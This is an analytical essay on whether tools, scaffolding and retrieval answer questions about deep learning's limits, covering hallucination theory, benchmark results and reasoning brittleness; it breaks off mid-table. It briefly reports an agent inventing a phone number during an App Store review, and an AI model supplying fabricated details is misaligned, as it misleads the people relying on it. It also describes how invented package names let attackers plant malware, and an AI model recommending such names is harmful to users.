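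Brown's prediction doesn't extend to tools. He was happy for a chess-playing model to call a tool that checks whether a move is legal, as long as the model chose to call it, but he objected to letting the model take back an illegal move. He also pointed out that a model without web access can't work out somebody's date of birth by thinking longer if it doesn't already know it. So if he is right, the instructions telling a model how to proceed will disappear, but the search engine and interpreter may remain, in which case the system would still have the symbolic component the sceptics argue for.

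Anthropic makes a similar prediction about its own products in *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which says that harnesses encode assumptions about what Claude can't do, and that "those assumptions grow stale as Claude gets more capable". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers added resets that cleared its input. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, according to *Agent = Model + Harness*, a guide by the software vendor Zapvol.

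Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, makes a similar point in a podcast interview quoted in *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*. He says developers can do engineering work to extend a model's capability by "maybe 10-20%", or just wait for the next model. His team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. Versolexis, which collects quotations from the interview, also quotes him as saying that no part of Claude Code was around six months earlier. This shows that the code goes out of date quickly, but not that it is shrinking, since a team can replace an old harness with a larger one.

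Some of Anthropic's experience suggests the opposite. In an engineering post, Anthropic reports that it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of that post, says that Claude 4.6 had less need for engineers to divide a project into short stages. But without the harness, the result was still a prototype that didn't work rather than a usable application. The evaluator is a language model too, so this is evidence that models still need outside criticism, but not that the criticism has to be symbolic.

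Hans Gundlach, Zachary Brown and colleagues compared harnesses across several benchmarks in 2026. They considered it possible that stronger models would make elaborate scaffolding unnecessary, but thought it more likely that scaffolds would remain important or become more so. Noam Brown's later comments also allow for this. According to a summary of a more recent interview in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, even publicly available models such as GPT-5.5 have latent abilities that enough computation and scaffolding can unlock. That is close to what Aschenbrenner said in 2024, and suggests that a new model can make an old harness obsolete while giving developers a reason to build another.

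## The case that the aids settle neither question

One can accept that tools have made language models far more capable without concluding anything about hybrids or the limits of deep learning. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, take roughly this position. Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, is less neutral, because he is sure that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. But he doesn't think their success as products counts against his view, and he doesn't want to combine them with symbolic systems either. All three think that success at one kind of work is weak evidence about other kinds, though they divide the kinds differently.

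Kapoor and Narayanan's group has accepted large gains on its own benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent (a model that acts through tools) can reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's harness and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors raised the second score to 95%. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the team's harness than in Claude Code, so the improvement depended on how well the model and the harness suited each other.

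### The argument from checkability

Suppose the manager of the ferry port now asks whether to build a second terminal. A program can check a growth rate instantly, but it can't check a recommendation about the terminal. The outcome depends on rival ports and fuel prices, and may take fifteen years to become clear. Even then, nobody will know what would have happened if the port had chosen differently.

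The argument starts from the claim that aids help most where answers are easy to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Quick checks let a search program discard bad attempts and let developers train a network on huge numbers of problems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that for such training the system must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. The port can't meet these conditions with its terminal, because it can't build the terminal many times.

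This claim applies better to verifiers, search and training on verifiable rewards than to the other aids. A search engine can find traffic forecasts for the terminal, and an interpreter can work out the loan repayments, even if nobody can check the final recommendation.

Much valuable work can't be checked easily. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. They think AI greatly shortens the middle part, but that better models alone won't automate the other two. Even in programming, automatic checks miss a lot. SWE-bench uses automated tests to judge whether a model has fixed a real software problem, but the software's maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass, according to Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier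 AI capabilities*. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on coding agents, argues that checking complex programs has become harder than generating them, because any verifier is only a stand-in for what the user wanted.

Gains on checkable tasks are weak evidence of gains on other tasks, partly because of how researchers measure progress. A benchmark needs precise tasks and automatic grading, and, as Kapoor and colleagues put it, "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". A rising score may therefore reflect training on very similar tasks. They add that benchmarks can understate ability, for instance when a website's anti-robot test blocks an agent that could otherwise do the job. In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which needed human help. It forgot where the right login credentials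 were stored, and it invented a phone number for the review process.

That trial shows that agents can handle some messy work outside benchmarks. The argument therefore works only if skill gained on checkable tasks mostly doesn't transfer to other tasks. If it does transfer, gains on checkable tasks are good evidence about ability on the others.

### Capability against reliability

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that average scores hide unreliable behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents could browse the web, run code and handle files on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and they served simulated airline customers on 26 tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail on purpose, and asked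 the agents how confident they were.

To measure consistency, they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because a user knows what to expect from either. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and many models still did worse on reworded instructions. Newer models' confidence estimates were more accurate on average, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

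These agents had tools, so the study is evidence that tools don't automatically remove brittleness. It also complicates the argument from checkability, because although the researchers could grade the tasks, the agents didn't have the answer key while they worked, and a real customer wouldn't have one either.

The study used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, and CORE-Bench results show how much a different harness can matter. In *New Paper*, a February 2026 post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also discuss how they might be wrong. They expect slower progress than a straight-line extension of the trend, which would give perfect reliability in three years. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also say it's an open question whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and more computation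 at the time of use, will improve everything together or whether developers will have to work on each weakness separately.

### A test without an answer key

In a later experiment, members of the same group and their collaborators gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

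*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents abandoned promising ideas after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so having reviewers wasn't enough in this case.

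Two papers are a very small sample. The judges knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also didn't separate the network's contribution from the harness's. In these two cases, strong engineering came without good research judgement, but the experiment doesn't show whether more training on checkable tasks would have helped.

### LeCun's case for a different network

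LeCun's objection would stand even if every task were easy to check. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings. He draws the boundary at the physical world, which is different from Kapoor and Narayanan's boundary, since it's easy to check whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher but hard to check whether an essay is any good.

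He thinks that human-level intelligence needs a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action. If s is the current state and a is an action, the model computes

s′ = f(s, a),

where s′ is the predicted next state. A system can then plan by trying out actions inside the model and choosing those with the best predicted result. Brown University (2026) reports a lecture in which LeCun proposed training such systems on images, video, audio and scientific data, and dismissed the idea that language models will reach human level as "complete BS". His proposed design is JEPA, short for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. As Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) explains, it learns abstract representations instead of generating every detail. In a film of a ferry docking, such a network might predict the ship's position but ignore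 the exact shape of each wave.

AMI Labs' approach differs from the hybrid that the sceptics want. While still at Meta, LeCun told Communications of the ACM that networks "absolutely" did not need a specific mechanism for symbol manipulation. He wanted deep-learning systems that could reason, probably by satisfying constraints, and said that others could call this neurosymbolic if they liked. If AMI Labs succeeded, deep learning would have won without language models at the centre. Marcus might still claim some credit, because planning with a world model involves search, and he counted AlphaGo's tree search as symbolic.

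LeCun is more confident than his evidence warrants. He points out that there are still no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars, but this shows only that current methods haven't produced them yet. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, but investors' interest doesn't show that the architecture works. LeCun agreed in *AI for the Real World*, speaking to Gamble, that today's models are useful, so their commercial success doesn't show whether he is right about human-level intelligence.

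### More checks, and skills that carry over

The best reply to all this is that automatic rewards keep spreading to new subjects. *CAPE* (2025) cites a finding by Su and colleagues that different models largely agree on whether an answer in medicine, chemistry, economics or education is right, provided they have an expert's answer to compare it with. *RLPR* (2025) describes a way to train a model without a separate verifier, by rewarding it according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer. Both methods extend automatic rewards well beyond maths and code, but they still need reference answers, and the decision about the ferry terminal doesn't have one.

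In *Import AI 429*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) says that models are already extremely close to human performance on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from about 44 occupations. OpenAI designed the test for grading by human experts, so it covers work that has no simple automatic check. The result is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that progress is confined to maths and code. However, people defined each task beforehand, and the scores don't show whether the models' skill carried over from checkable problems or came from training on office work.

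To show transfer, researchers would need to train copies of one model on different material, using the same method and amount of training. They would train one copy only on checkable problems. Judges who didn't know which copy was which would then compare them on work with no answer key. The comparison should include a copy trained directly on that kind of work, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement was large or small.

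In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Qwen3, with four billion weights, on 5,000 prompts at a time. In some runs the reward came from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference, and in others it came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation, with another language model as the judge.

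| Training | MATH500, a maths test (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts with a verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects with a verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat prompts with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths alone therefore transferred substantially to chat, producing about 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that came from training on chat and about 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. Exposure to more maths can't alone explain this, because training the model to imitate worked solutions left its AlpacaEval score at 5.2%. But more checkable material may not close the gap with chat training, since another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, reached only 30.3%.

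The size of the gap depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash judging, the AlpacaEval score fell to 8.9% for maths training and 21.9% for chat training. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies, without long reasoning. The result refutes the idea that nothing carries over, but giving a better chat answer is very different from making good research decisions for six days, so the result provides little evidence about the hardest cases.

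Chat training also raised the maths score, by almost as much as maths training did, although the reward model had no access to reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like. If larger models behave similarly, developers may need symbolic checkers less than either Marcus or the argument from checkability implies.

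### Where the three cases part

The three cases disagree on five points:

1. **Whether the weaknesses persist in the bare model.** Marcus expects them to, because he thinks networks don't reliably learn rules. His opponents expect training to wear them down. The reliability study can't decide between them, since its agents had tools.
2. **Whether the aids remove the weaknesses.** An aid might remove an error, make it rarer, or only move it to a place where nobody checks. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about the last of these.
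3. **Who deserves credit for the gain.** The candidates are the network, the symbolic tools, the harness and the checks used in training. CORE-Bench suggests that their contributions may not simply add up.
4. **What counts as a hybrid.** On the loosest definition, any model that calls an interpreter qualifies. LeCun doesn't mind the label, but rejects a built-in symbolic mechanism.
5. **What was forecast.** A claim that larger networks would stop improving is different from a claim that AI would stall, or that language models will never reach human level. Kapoor has made a forecast of his own with co-authors in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025): existing benchmarks will probably reach their ceiling by 2028, but AI will go on failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

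## Hallucination without and with retrieval

Researchers can test separately whether a weakness persists in the unaided model and whether an aid removes it. Hallucination is a convenient first case because the same model can answer the same questions with and without a search engine. A mathematical theory of hallucination also predicts what kinds of fact an unaided model will invent.

### Why a good predictor invents facts

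The theory covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that don't follow any rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining* as another example.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered an idealised collection of n documents, each containing at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods. They assumed that all the statements missing from the collection look equally likely to be true. They then proved that, with at least 99% probability,

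hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. C is the model's miscalibration, which is zero if its probabilities match how often statements occur in real text. F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods.

M estimates how much the documents leave out. Suppose that 100 million documents each give one person's birthday, and that 20 million of them are the only document to give that person's birthday. If you remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that no remaining document gives the same birthday. The next new document therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the collection lacks. A calibrated model imitates such text, so about a fifth of its birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays it has never seen, and it can only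 guess those birthdays. The model may remember the facts it saw once perfectly well, since M uses them only to estimate the share of facts it never saw.

The 2023 bound proves nothing about birthdays, though. Every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is far more than M. The bound is useful where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as with posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai and Vempala suggest that if half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. The bound also depends heavily on the assumption about missing statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with a weaker assumption becomes uninformative once the collection is large enough.

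Two years later Kalai and colleagues, including Vempala, proved a bound that does work for birthdays. It also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know":

error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here S is the share of the N training examples that are the only one to answer their question, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is the calibration error at a single threshold. The bound again holds with at least 99% probability. In the birthday example S is 0.2, W is 364 and N is 100 million, so

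error rate ≥ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least about 18% of the birthday questions wrong. The minimum error rate can't be much higher, because the paper also shows that some calibrated method gets at most about 20% wrong in this example.

The birthday bound follows from a more general result about telling valid statements from false ones:

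error rate ≥ 2m − V/W − δ

V and W are now the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and m is the fraction of statements the model misclassifies when half are valid and half are random wrong ones. The model classifies a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/W. If the model can't distinguish real birthdays from invented ones, m is close to a half, and nearly all its statements about those birthdays will be wrong. The general result also covers models that are a poor fit for a task, as DeepSeek-V3 was for counting letters.

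Both bounds hold for any learning method, so a symbolic learner that imitated the same documents would face the same lower limits on hallucination. Hallucination of this kind is therefore poor evidence for Marcus's view that neural networks are the problem. Errors about facts that appear many times in the training text may support his view better, because the theory gives no reason to expect them. For example, titles of published articles appear in CVs, indexes and other papers, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store all the titles, and say this justifies consulting a database of facts when the model answers, even one built only from the training text. Their explanation is close to Marcus's complaint that networks have no separate records for individuals.

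The bounds allow a model to hallucinate less by being less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A chatbot that had learned to say "I don't know" more often than its training text does could hallucinate at a rate below the floor for a calibrated model. The exact sizes of the terms in the bounds are also unreliable guides in practice. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which the influence of miscalibration and of facts that appear only once in the training data varied greatly with the model and the data, and only the general pattern held.

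### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual all-or-nothing grading discourages it. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, it scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use all-or-nothing grading. The exception, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't know", though its scoring guide may still rank that below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

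"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure of its answer then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

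This explains what a model would learn if its developers tuned it to top the leaderboards. It doesn't show how closely developers' own rewards resemble those tests, and a company that privately penalised wrong answers could already be training its models to abstain.

### Invented software packages

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Package names are useful for testing bare models because a name either existed in the registry when the model produced it or did not. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the prompts from a study of 2024's models. The five models produced 199,840 responses in April 2026, and Churilov checked the package names in them against the live Python and JavaScript registries.

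The newer models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%, while commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model in the new group, invented 4.80%. The worst rates have therefore fallen a long way, but the best rate has not improved. Earlier versions of the study gave higher figures, from 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because they counted some correct names as inventions.

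The reasoning settings limit what this shows about bare models at their best. To save money, Churilov ran the two Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 ran at their defaults. GPT-5.4-mini also refused, or returned no usable code, in 31.51% of cases. Two of the five are smaller, cheaper models, so the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is not between the best models of each year.

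A program could check each package name against the registry before installing anything. This would catch names that don't exist, but it wouldn't show that a package is safe or matches the model's description. Attackers can register a harmful package under an invented name, and all five models invented 104 of the same names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had a package within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

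### How retrieval works

The lookup is a very simple kind of retrieval, since the program knows exactly which name to look for. A question in ordinary English needs more steps. In the classic design, the first two happen before anybody asks anything:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages. The ferry port's annual report might yield 200, one of which contains the passenger totals.
2. A separate network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
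3. When a question arrives, the same network embeds it. Software then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's and keeps the top few.
4. The software inserts those passages into the language model's input, next to the question, and the model generates an answer.

A common way to rank passages is to multiply the question's list of numbers by each passage's, number by number, and add up the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.6, 0.8) and the passage with the passenger totals is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage about the café on board, at (1, 0), scores 0.6. The score measures similarity of meaning, not truth, so last year's totals may score as well as this year's.

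A model without retrieval draws its answer from p(answer | question), and retrieval changes this to p(answer | question, passages). The theory above gives no reason for a model to contradict a passage in its input, because a program could in principle compare the answer with the passage and discard any mistakes.

A single search can easily miss the answer, however. Suppose the port's operator changed its name in 2025. A search for the old name finds the 2024 total and an announcement of the change, but not the 2025 total. Someone has to read the announcement to know to search for the new name. Mishra and colleagues describe newer systems that work in a loop. The system keeps a memory, which begins with the user's question. At each step, the model reads the memory and chooses an action, such as searching, reasoning, using another tool or stopping. The system adds the result to the memory and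 repeats the process until the model stops or reaches a step limit. With the ferry question, the model could read about the name change, search again under the new name and then answer. It could also pick up a mistake early and base every later search on it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Retrieval works very well on short questions with one undisputed answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test made up of such questions. Roughly 3% of the test's questions contain errors, so there is little room for improvement. Models without retrieval can also do well on subjects the web covers extensively. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family has hallucination rates as low as about 1% without browsing, which fits the theory that models have least trouble with facts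 they have seen many times.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test, HalluHard, from 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

An automatic judge splits the answers into claims, searches the web for the cited sources, and reads them in full, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, where citations are rare, it looks instead for invented packages, functions and arguments, and marks the whole response as faulty if it finds one.

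Two postgraduate students checked the judge's verdicts on about 120 claims from ten responses about research. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. This is decent agreement, but the sample was small and covered only one of the four subjects.

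These are the hallucination rates for the two models tested both ways, in percent:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
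| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, so it is worth having. But nearly a third of the claims or responses were still faulty, and the rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons.

A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source, and citing sources from memory is much harder than answering from memory. The 60% rate without search therefore doesn't mean that Claude was wrong 60% of the time.

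It's still fair to compare bare models with each other, and newer ones did better. GPT-5 without reasoning averaged 71.8%, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 58.8%. The weakness appears large but shrinking. All the models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may well have even lower rates.

Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about obscure and nonexistent artworks and papers. The models abstained more often on the nonexistent ones and tended to guess about the obscure ones. A likely reason is that an obscure paper, unlike an invented one, leaves some trace in the training text, which makes a guess look worthwhile.

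### False references and unsupported claims

HalluHard counts both made-up references and real references that don't support the claim as hallucinations. Search made faulty references much rarer, but unsupported claims remained common. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Even with search, the source didn't support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's.

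One unsupported claim in the study was that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper does introduce SimpleQA, but it says the answers should not change over time. A reader who clicked on the link would find a real paper on the right subject and would have to read it to spot the mistake. Even as search makes errors rarer, it can therefore make the remaining ones harder to notice.

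The search tools cause part of the problem. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited papers more often than Claude, which cited more encyclopedias, and this may explain why GPT-5.2 had more unsupported claims. A tool that opened PDFs might lower the rate without any change to the network.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers, because the model processes the whole conversation each time and builds on its own earlier text. In programming, however, the rate fell in later turns as the questions became narrower.

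Wrong citations do some of their most obvious harm in law, and several companies sell research tools to lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, assessed the reliability of leading products and is the source of 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions. Across all 250 questions, search lowered Claude's hallucination rate by about 12 percentage points and raised GPT-5.2's by about two. But HalluHard tested general models searching the open web, so its figures can't be applied to products that search a curated library of cases.

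### When the search results conflict

A web search often returns several answers to the same question. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions for which a search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. It measures accuracy, which isn't quite the same as hallucination, because a model gets no credit for admitting it doesn't know.

| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
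|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

On the 254 questions of Seal-Hard, search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, mostly because of questions it could have answered from memory. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change, but rose slightly on fast-changing facts, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Poor search results seem to have displaced knowledge the model already had.

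How a model gets search results also affects its score. Software pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's input, whereas the OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's own search. When Pham and colleagues pasted results into GPT-4.1's input in the same way, it scored 14.6%, slightly below its score without search. This suggests that learning to search helps a model more than just having results.

The scores understate how useful search is in everyday use, because the researchers picked questions that earlier models had failed to answer correctly. People found them hard too. Five researchers with unlimited access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best of them scored 64.0%. The best model in that comparison, OpenAI's o3, scored 28.0%. GPT-5 scored higher, but it was tested after the questions were public, so it may have seen them in training or found the answers online.

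Models often answered incorrectly even when they had the right pages. Given only pages that contained or implied the answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% of questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 49.2%. Adding irrelevant pages lowered accuracy further. With the useful document placed first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy dropped from 24.0% with 12 misleading documents to 3.9% with 30. But the position of the useful document made little difference to the newer models, so the tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long input may be fading.

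### Errors after the right text has arrived

A system can find the right document, or get the right output from a tool, and still give a wrong answer. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into four types. If a tool correctly returned the port's two annual totals for the ferry question, the model might contradict them by writing 1.04 million for 2025 instead of 1.40 million. It might add something the output doesn't contain, such as that tourism caused the growth. It might leave out a figure the user asked for, or offer to book a ticket when it has no booking tool. Ivanov and colleagues made many of their examples by editing correct answers or tool outputs, and took the naturally occurring ones from small open-weight models, so the collection is better for training error detectors than for estimating how often leading models make such mistakes.

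RAGTruth, an older collection of answers written from supplied documents, gives some idea of how often earlier models added unsupported content. Human annotators found such content in 943 of the 2,700 test-set answers (35%), according to figures in Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In one case, the source document described a woman who could go to prison for 15 years, and the model added, without support, that police had arrested her on 26 March.

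In principle, a program can compare each claim with the source and remove the unsupported ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried this on answers that another program had already flagged as suspicious. Their checker, itself a language model, caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but the annotators had accepted 60% of the claims it marked as unsupported. Deleting every marked claim left only 64% of the text. So although answers that never go beyond their documents are possible in theory, producing them with an imperfect checker can mean losing a lot of good material.

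Current leading models are much better at reading information from a description than at working out its consequences. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) described small game worlds to models and asked questions about them. When the answer was in plain view, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 3.7% of the time. When the models had to work out what an action would cause, the rates were 25.3% and 20.1%, respectively. With extended thinking, Claude's error rate on these harder questions rose to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues count any false claim about the game world as a hallucination, though mistakes about what an action would cause are closer to faulty reasoning. If the same pattern holds for real documents, retrieval should be more reliable when the text states the answer than when the model has to infer it.

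### An experiment that would settle the point

To find out whether retrieval cures hallucination, researchers could give a current model the same questions under four conditions:

1. No documents.
2. Only a passage that contains the answer.
3. The same passage among many misleading ones.
4. Free use of a search engine.

The questions should range from famous facts to obscure ones, and include some that no available document answers. Human judges who don't know whether the model used retrieval would sort its claims into false ones, true ones with bad sources, and sound ones. They would also count how often it abstained, because a model that refuses every hard question makes few errors but is of little use.

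Errors that a model makes with free search but not when given the right passage would come from the search, and better search tools could remove them. Better search would not fix errors that remain when the model is given only the right passage, because those would come from the network. SealQA found many errors of this second kind in models that are now old, so repeating that part of the test on the newest models would be especially informative.

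Researchers would need to repeat the condition without documents on several generations of models. If newer models made fewer errors about obscure facts while answering as many questions, they would be learning more. If they made fewer errors only because they abstained more, they would still lack the facts but would hallucinate about them less often. Either result would count against the view that larger networks can't become more trustworthy. If the error rate stayed flat across generations while search kept lowering it by about half, the sceptics would have strong evidence that models need outside help with facts.

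## Brittle reasoning without and with code execution

A search engine can supply a missing fact, but it can't help a model that has all the facts and reasons badly from them. Such a model may choose the wrong method, or make a mistake while carrying out the right one. A code interpreter should prevent only the second kind of error, so the most useful experiments show which kind a model made.

### Why long exact procedures are hard

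A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whether that token finishes a cliché or a long multiplication. If a procedure has more steps than fit into one pass through the model's layers, the model has to write intermediate results into its output and read them back. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviews theoretical work suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can't solve several classes of problem unaided, and that writing out intermediate results eases this limit but can require a vast number of tokens.

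The Tower of Hanoi shows how fast the tokens add up. To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which is where the 2ⁿ − 1 moves come from. Ten discs therefore need 1,023. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so the full list takes about 10,000. Under the same simplifying assumptions as in the earlier example of a 100-step argument, a model that gets each token right with probability p has a chance of pᵀ of writing T tokens without an error. For 10,000 tokens this is about 37% if p is 99.99%, and less than 0.005% if p is 99.9%.

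Under the formula, a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. With 99.9% accuracy per token, a model would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five discs, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The model would be no worse at choosing each move with nine discs than with seven, but the list of moves is four times as long. Lawsen thinks the formula is a poor guide to real models, because it assumes they can't recognise their limits and adapt. It is still a useful baseline, because a sharp drop in accuracy is weak evidence about reasoning unless it is sharper than the formula predicts. The formula also shows how much a model could gain from a small improvement in p, for example by voting on each step.

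### School maths with the details changed

Models can also fail on short problems, where there is little to copy. GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 school maths questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They made some versions harder by adding clauses. For example, the price of a phone call might fall after 10 minutes, fall again after 25, and then qualify for a discount. In another set, they added a remark that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. These are the scores of four of the 25 models, in percent:

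| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
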